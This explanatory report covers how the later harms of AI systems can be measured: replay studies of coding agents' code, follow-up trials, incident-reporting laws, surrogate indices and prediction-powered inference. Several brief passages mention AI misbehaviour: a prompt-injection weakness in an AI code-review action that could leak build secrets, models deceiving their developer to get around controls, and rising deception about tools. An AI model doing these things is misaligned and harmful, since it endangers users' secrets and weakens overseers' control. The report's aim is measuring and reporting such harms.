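CodeThread, which Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) present in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, does this as follows:

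1. A program deletes the body of some functions in a real project, leaving their names and inputs.
2. An agent writes the missing code, which must pass the project's existing tests.
3. An agent then tackles a real problem from the project's history, starting from the first agent's code.
4. The same model tackles the same problem starting from the original human code.

Patel and colleagues tried this with four models on four sets of tasks. Success was lower from agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark with the largest edits:

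| Model, on SWE-Bench Pro | Success from human code | Success from agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6% | 36.7% |

Each model had one attempt per task, so some of the smaller differences are probably chance.

Standard complexity measures of the agents' first piece of code did not predict which later tasks would fail. The clearest warning sign in the code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty value. Both versions pass if the existing tests never try a missing value. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine the failures that followed such changes, and it traced only about a fifth of them to the change itself.

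Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent did the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Across five coding systems and two models, the share of these tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

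Requiring the tests from earlier tasks to pass as well widened the gap to 14.0 points. Nearly all of it came from cases where the agent's code was already failing earlier tests when the new task began:

| Agent's code at the start of the task | Cases | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
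| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind broken behaviour rather than code that is hard to build on. This conflicts with CodeThread, where the agent's code had passed the existing tests and still led to more failures. The two experiments used different models and tasks. In CodeThread, the agent also rewrote exactly the functions that the later task would need, so any hidden difference was more likely to affect that task. The experiments disagree about the average, but both include cases where a fault passed every test at first and surfaced later.

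In one of these cases, from Pan and colleagues, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model had to make a schedule-reading program work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that the old code used. The human developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code that developers added later relied on the shared definitions, so 8 of 10 tests in the third task failed in the agent's version. The replay showed these failures happening, though a reviewer could have foreseen them.

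### Comparing the replays with the real record

Both the replays and the follow-up of real projects suggest that agents' code causes somewhat more trouble later, but they differ on how much. In the real projects, bug fixes changed 4.0% of the lines agents wrote within six months, and the difference from human code was small enough for the choice of method to matter. In the replays, most agents broke something in most of the long tasks.

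Much of this gap probably exists because the replays leave out human maintainers. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a change that failed its tests stayed in the project, and the next task began on top of it. A real maintainer would usually reject such a change or ask the agent to repair it, so the failing version would never enter Xia and Miller's data. Pan and colleagues' agents also couldn't see the tests they were failing. The results therefore apply best to agents that work unattended, and will tend to overstate the damage for a project with careful reviewers.

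A replay can also understate later failures, because its record comes from different code. Suppose the human developers of a calendar program mishandled leap years, then fixed the fault and added a test after a user complained. An agent's version might handle leap years correctly but fail when the clocks change. No user ever ran that version, so nobody reported the failure and the replay has no test for it. Replays are good at checking whether an agent repeats mistakes that people made and found, but much worse at exposing mistakes that only the agent makes.

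To measure how much these problems matter, researchers could take agents' pull requests that real projects merged a year ago, replay the following months from each one, and check whether the changes flagged in the replay were the ones that later needed bug fixes. None of these benchmarks makes that comparison. Without it, a developer can use a replay to choose between two agents but can't convert the replay's failure rate into an expected number of real failures.

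A change that an agent writes today has no later history to judge it by. The developer can replay old projects, but this shows only how the agent usually performs. The developer can also invent later tasks, as SlopCodeBench does, but these will include only the needs that someone thought of.

### Failures that come from outside the code

Replay works best when the cause of a failure lies in the code and the changes that developers make to it. Many serious failures also need something from outside:

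| Later failure | Whether a replay can find it |
|---|---|
| A change breaks something that used to work | Yes, if a test covers it |
| The code is hard to extend | Yes, by running the same later tasks from different starting code |
| Attackers find a new method | Only if someone thinks of the method first |
| The system slows or stops under unusual load | Only at loads that someone tries |
| A new law or customer changes what the system must do | Only if the change is in the recorded history or someone invents it |
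| The people who run the system misuse it | No, unless the test includes them |

Load is the easiest of the outside causes to simulate. Suppose an agent writes a function that compares every customer record with every other record. With 1,000 records, it makes about 500,000 comparisons and finishes in half a second. With 100,000 records, it makes about 5 billion and takes nearly an hour and a half. The project's tests would probably use a few dozen records and pass instantly. A developer who thinks to try 100,000 will find the fault in an afternoon, without any real customers. Knowing which load to try is harder. For example, a developer may not foresee that every customer will log in during the same minute because a bank has failed.

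Failures caused by attackers are harder to find this way, because attackers look for whatever the designers didn't consider. Xia and Miller cite a vulnerability in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which projects use to review pull requests automatically. After reading untrusted content, the tool could expose secrets from the project's build system, such as passwords and keys. The weakness was in an AI tool that reviews code, and Xia and Miller don't trace it to code that an AI wrote. But a replay of a project's history would miss this kind of weakness. Old pull requests contain few attempts to trick an AI reviewer, because no AI was reviewing them, so the tool could have worked perfectly on all of them.

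A weakness can also remain in widely used code for years before anyone recognises it. In 2013, the developers of Log4j, a Java library that records what a program does, added a feature that could fetch information from other computers. In December 2021, the public learned that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one specially written line of text. The feature had worked as its developers intended for eight years. Replaying the first seven of those years would not have revealed the weakness, because nobody had yet written a test for the attack.

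Misuse by the people who run a system leaves even less trace in the code. An agent might write a sound program that asks a nurse to confirm every unusual dose. If the warnings come too often, busy nurses may start confirming them without reading them, or a manager may switch them off. The program would still pass every test, and no commit would record the change. The hospital would discover the problem only by watching how staff use the program, or from what happens to a patient.

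## Whether real outcomes arrive in time, and how few are enough

Real outcomes can be the best evidence in principle but little help in practice. They may arrive after the developer has replaced the model, the harm may be too rare for any affordable trial to detect, or nobody may be able to connect the harm with the AI.

### Follow-up and the pace of release

The randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya took more than 13 months from enrolling its first patient to acceptance by a journal. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients for 12 weeks from 22 April 2025 and finished follow-up two weeks later. They submitted the paper four and a half months after that, and the journal accepted it another five and a half months later, on 2 June 2026.

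Developers release models much faster than that. By early September 2026, Google had released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart, according to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). 9to5Google (2026) quotes the company's target of "almost at a monthly cadence". Flash models are Google's smaller ones, and Shao adds that the company repeatedly delayed its larger Pro model, so a monthly pace is the fast end of the range. At that pace, follow-up periods compare like this:

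| Outcome | Time until it shows | New models by then, at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial | 14 days | 0 or 1 |
| Emotional health in the companionship trial | 4 weeks | 1 |
| Bromide poisoning | 3 months | 3 |
| Bug fixes to agents' code | 6 months | 6 |
| Deaths in CAST | 10 months on average | 10 |
| Losses from high fund fees | 30 years | 360 |

Most of the delay in Kenya came after follow-up ended. A developer that analysed its own data straight away could have had the main result in about 14 weeks, which is slow but much faster than 13 months.

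A late result is also useful to anyone still using the model. GPT-4o was about a year old when the Kenyan trial began, and a clinic that has built a tool on one model won't necessarily switch every month. But evidence from an old model is useful for the newest one only if it carries over.

Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability" and expect newer versions to have better reasoning and safety filtering. That is a reasonable guess about averages, but some kinds of misbehaviour may still become more common. Deception about tools, for example, was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous model.

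In the formula for expected harms, some estimates carry over from one model release to the next better than others. The number of harmful answers depends on the model, so the developer has to measure it again for every release. The share that people act on depends partly on the users and partly on how persuasive the model is. The share of those that do damage depends mostly on facts about the world. Bromide is equally poisonous whichever model suggests it, so a developer can keep using old evidence about what happens to people who eat it.

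This works for each kind of mistake separately but can fail for the total. Suppose people act on 100 harmful answers from an old model. Ten are wrong doses, which do damage 20% of the time, and 90 are bad diet tips, which do damage 1% of the time:

10 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.01 = 2.9 harms

People act on only 50 harmful answers from the new model, but 30 of them are wrong doses:

30 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 6.2 harms

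A developer who applied the old average of 2.9 harms per 100 answers to the new model would expect about 1.5 harms and get four times as many. If the new model makes a kind of mistake the old one never made, the developer has no earlier evidence to use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer follows up *n* conversations and finds no harm at all. The true rate of harm, *p*, could still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

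(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nothing happens in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

In the Kenyan trial, independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to AI Consult, which officers used with 4,693 of the patients analysed. If the reviewers were right, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,600. That is reassuring for one clinic, but over ten million visits, a rate that high would mean about 6,400 serious harms.

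For a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer would have to follow up 30 million conversations without finding a case to bring the upper bound down to that rate. A service with 100 million conversations a day (a made-up figure) would reach 30 million in about seven hours, and the harm would affect ten people a day. The difficulty is finding out what happened after the conversations. At $5 per follow-up call, 30 million calls would cost $150 million, and the developer might have to pay again for the next model.

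Simulating more conversations doesn't solve this by itself, because the harm is far too rare for a method like OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure.

Knowing which conversations to follow up greatly reduces how many are needed. If the harm arises only when people ask about replacing something in their diet with a chemical, and one conversation in 10,000 is about that, then the rate among those conversations is 1 in 1,000. Following up 3,000 of them would be enough. A simulation can suggest which conversations to follow, and this may be one of its best uses. But if the harm also occurs in conversations that nobody thought were risky, following up these 3,000 gives no information about it there.

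The rule of three also requires a harm that has no other common cause. If one user in 1,000 goes to hospital in a given month anyway, ten million users will have about 10,000 admissions. Chance alone can move that total by about 200 in either direction, so one extra admission would be undetectable.

### How a harm reaches the developer

Phoning 30 million people to find rare harms is impractical, so developers depend on others to bring them to light. A user may complain, a family may sue, or a journalist may write a story that ends up in an incident database such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers of the most capable models have to monitor the media, research papers and incident databases, and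 give users and third parties a clear way to report harm.

Much gets lost on the way. As an illustration with made-up shares, suppose a model harms 1,000 people. Half of them notice that something is wrong, a fifth of those suspect the AI, and a tenth of those tell anyone who passes it on:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 reports

If only a share *d* of harms comes to light, the rule of three becomes

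p ≈ 3/(d × n)

If *d* is 1%, as in this example, a developer would need three billion conversations without a report, instead of 30 million, to conclude that the harm occurs less than once in ten million conversations. Nobody knows *d*, and a newspaper story about chatbots and poisoning could double the reports in a week without any change in the harm. Report counts are therefore a poor way to compare two models, though a report is much better evidence that a kind of harm exists.

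According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission believes that information about the lead-up to an incident is often fragmented or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident. The Commission therefore wants providers to record relevant information before anything goes wrong.

Lawsuits can reveal more detail, but usually only when the harm is serious enough to justify the cost. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, and their complaint quoted the conversations at length. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The two sides had a long record of what ChatGPT wrote to him, but they still disagreed about what would have happened if he had not used it.

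### What the law requires developers to report

Governments have begun to make reporting compulsory. The main rules differ in whether somebody has to be hurt first:

| Rules | Developer must report | Is misbehaviour without harm enough? | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Only for breaches of rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028 |
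| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Only for breaches of rights | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Only for deceiving the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Only for deceiving the developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2027 |

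High-risk systems under the EU rules include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* confirms that the duty to report incidents moved to the later dates along with the other high-risk rules. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* counts the reporting deadlines from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

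The European Commission draft counts a stay in hospital as serious harm to health. It also separates an incident, which causes harm, from what the OECD calls an "AI hazard", which could have caused harm but didn't. A medical system that misreads a scan has malfunctioned, but the provider has no serious incident to report if a doctor catches the mistake and the patient is unharmed. Interference with rights is a partial exception. A hiring system that excludes applicants by ethnicity is reportable if the interference is large enough, and an investigator can establish that from the system's decisions without following any applicant's career.

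The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define the same four kinds of incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", and the third is death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke the deception.

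Reporting deception before anyone is hurt makes sense, because once a deceptive model causes harm, it may be too late to do much about it. The two laws also cover models that a developer uses only internally, where there are no customers to complain.

Catastrophic harm means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists this high threshold among the law's limits. A chatbot that poisoned a thousand people in separate conversations would probably never trigger a report under either law, and the bromide case certainly wouldn't have. In the EU, the same case might have counted as a serious incident involving a general-purpose model if the man had lived there and OpenAI had accepted that ChatGPT was a likely cause.

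Short deadlines also do little to reduce the longest delays. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. In the bromide case, no deadline would have started while the man was poisoning himself, because OpenAI knew nothing about him.

Other developers may not learn of an incident until much later. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that California will share them with legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets blacked out. California will start publishing summary reports in 2027, and New York will start publishing anonymised totals in 2028. If a model in New York deceives its developer in February 2027, a rival with a similar model may read about it eleven months later, and only as part of a total.

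The EU may be somewhat better at spotting patterns. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will receive incident reports for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one office could notice the same failure in several countries.

### Attribution without tracing each case

Even excellent records often can't establish what caused a single harm. CAST had far better data than any incident report. In that trial, 8.3% of patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. If the drugs saved nobody, the share of deaths in the drug group that they caused is

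(8.3 − 3.5) / 8.3 = 58%

For any one patient who died on the drugs, the best estimate from these figures is a 58% chance that the drugs were responsible. No one could tell which of these patients would have lived without the drugs, but the investigators could be confident that the drugs had killed people because they had assigned the drugs at random.

Developers can do the same when they release a model. For a few weeks, they could give the new model to a random half of their users and keep the other half on the old one. If they then follow up a random sample from each half, any clear difference in hospital admissions or missed loan payments must come from the change of model. They don't have to read any chats or ask users what they were thinking. The same limits apply as in Kenya. The samples have to be large, and comparing two models won't reveal a harm that both cause equally.

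Under New York's law, a developer may still assert that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so individual cases remain open to dispute.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A developer who can't wait a year for an outcome can try to predict it from what happens in the first few weeks. The surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed, does this by combining several early signals. Write *S* for the early signals, *X* for what the developer knew about each person beforehand, and *Y* for the later outcome. Older records, which contain all three, give the index:

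μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This is the average later outcome among people with the same early signals and background. In a new experiment, the developer observes only *S* and *X*, and estimates the long-term effect as

average μ with the new model − average μ with the old model

Suppose older records show that 1% of people who felt better three days after consulting a chatbot went to hospital within 90 days, compared with 5% of those who didn't feel better. With the old model, 85% feel better after three days, and with the new one 90% do:

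old model: 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 5% = 1.6%

new model: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.4%

After three days, the developer has a forecast that the new model will reduce admissions by 0.2 percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must assign people so that the groups are comparable, which randomisation does. The early signals must satisfy Prentice's criterion, meaning that the treatment affects the outcome only through them. The relation between the early signals and the outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

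The last two could easily fail for a chatbot. If the new model is simply more reassuring, more people will say they feel better, including some with appendicitis. Hidden causes can also bias the index. Healthier people tend to feel better sooner and stay out of hospital, so the old records may make feeling better look more important than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden causes can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the short-term signal but worsens the long-term result.

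The method has worked well in business, where companies can check its forecasts against actual results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared forecasts of a treatment's effect on customer revenue with customers' actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two were statistically indistinguishable. Choosing whom to target from short-term revenue alone had no detectable benefit.

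In the largest check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test groups to compare the conclusions drawn from 14 days of data with those drawn from 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But among the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days, the index identified only 79% by one measure and 65% by another. If most of the changes had no clear effect, the two methods would often agree simply because neither found one.

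For safety, missing a fifth or a third of the real effects would be a serious weakness. Netflix also had an easier task, because it used early observations of the same outcome it wanted to predict. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". What people watch in their first two weeks is a good guide to what they will watch in their ninth week. In the bromide case, by contrast, the man may have had no visible symptoms two weeks after he changed his diet.

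### Correcting a simulation with real cases

The surrogate index still needs early data from real people. A simulation can supply predictions before there are any, and a small number of real outcomes can then correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to do this without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. In the simplest version,

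corrected rate = average prediction over all cases + average of (outcome − prediction) over the followed cases

Suppose a simulator predicts harm for 100,000 users of a financial assistant, and the average prediction is 1.0%. The developer follows another 2,000 users, chosen at random. The simulator's average prediction for them is also 1.0%, but 32 of them, or 1.6%, come to harm. Then

corrected rate = 1.0% + (1.6% − 1.0%) = 1.6%

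The margin of error depends on both groups:

margin = 1.96 × √[Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n]

Here *f* is the prediction, *Y* is 1 for a person who is harmed and 0 for anyone else, *N* is the 100,000 and *n* is the 2,000. If the simulator gives everyone the same 1% risk, *f* doesn't vary and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.016 × 0.984 / 2,000) = 0.55 percentage points

So the true rate is probably between about 1.05% and 2.15%. The developer would have got the same answer from the 2,000 real cases without the 100,000 simulated ones. The simulation alone would have misled the developer. If it had recorded 1,000 harms among 100,000 simulated users, the estimate would have been 1% with a margin of only 0.06 points, and the developer would have been very confident in a figure that was much too low.

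To save real follow-up, the simulator has to predict *which* people will be harmed. Bad guesses can even do damage. If the simulator picks 1% of people at random as future victims, subtracting its guesses adds noise, and the margin grows from 0.55 to 0.70 points. A later version of the method, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, avoids this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

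corrected rate = λ × average prediction + average of (outcome − λ × prediction)

The first average covers the cases without follow-up and the second the cases with it. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the simulator, and with λ = 1 the formula is the original one. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the simulator is biased. With the best λ and many more simulated cases than real ones, the number of real cases needed shrinks in proportion to

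1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes for individual people. To match the precision of 2,000 real cases alone, a developer would need roughly:

| Correlation for individuals | Real cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,820 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 |
| 0.7 | 1,020 |
| 0.9 | 380 |

A correlation of 0.5 would be hard to reach. If the simulator named 32 of the 2,000 people as future victims, about 16 of them would have to be among the 32 who really were harmed. Random guessing would usually get one right or none. Even a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the follow-up by only a quarter. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 in predicting social science experiments doesn't show that a simulator could do this, because it concerned average effects across experiments, not individuals. If the simulated people are too alike, the simulator will do badly on this measure because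 it can't identify the few who will be harmed.

### How many real cases are enough

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many harms the developer observes, and much less on how many people it follows. For a rare harm, the margin as a share of the rate is about

2/√k

where *k* is the number of harms observed. With 32 harms it is about 35%, which matches the half a point in 1.6%. Getting it down to 25% takes about 64 harms, however rare they are:

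| Rate of harm | People to follow for about 64 harms |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 640,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 640 million |

A few thousand real cases are enough to estimate the rate of common harms, and a large developer can easily follow up that many. No realistic amount of follow-up will give a precise rate for very rare harms.

The followed cases also have to be representative. Suppose 100 of the financial assistant's 2,000 users never answer the phone, and 10% of those 100 have been harmed and may be avoiding calls from creditors. The 1,900 who answer include about 30 victims, a rate of 1.6%, but the full 2,000 include about 40, a rate of 2.0%. Missing 5% of users lowers the measured rate by almost the whole margin of error, and the formula for that margin doesn't account for this bias.

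A correction also becomes unreliable when the model changes. Suppose the simulator predicts a rate of 0.8% for the next version. The developer could add the old error of 0.6 percentage points and get 1.4%, or multiply by the old ratio of 1.6 and get about 1.3%. Neither adjustment is justified unless the simulator makes the same errors about the new model as about the old one. A correction can also become unreliable without a new model, for example if a company that tested its assistant on adults with steady jobs starts offering it to students.

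Checking whether the old correction still holds takes fewer cases than estimating a new one precisely. If the developer follows 500 users of the new version, a harm rate of 1.4% would mean about 7 harms, and a rate of 4% would mean about 20. The developer could detect a rise that large within weeks, if the harm appears that quickly. A rise from 1.4% to 1.8% would mean about 9 harms instead of 7, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.
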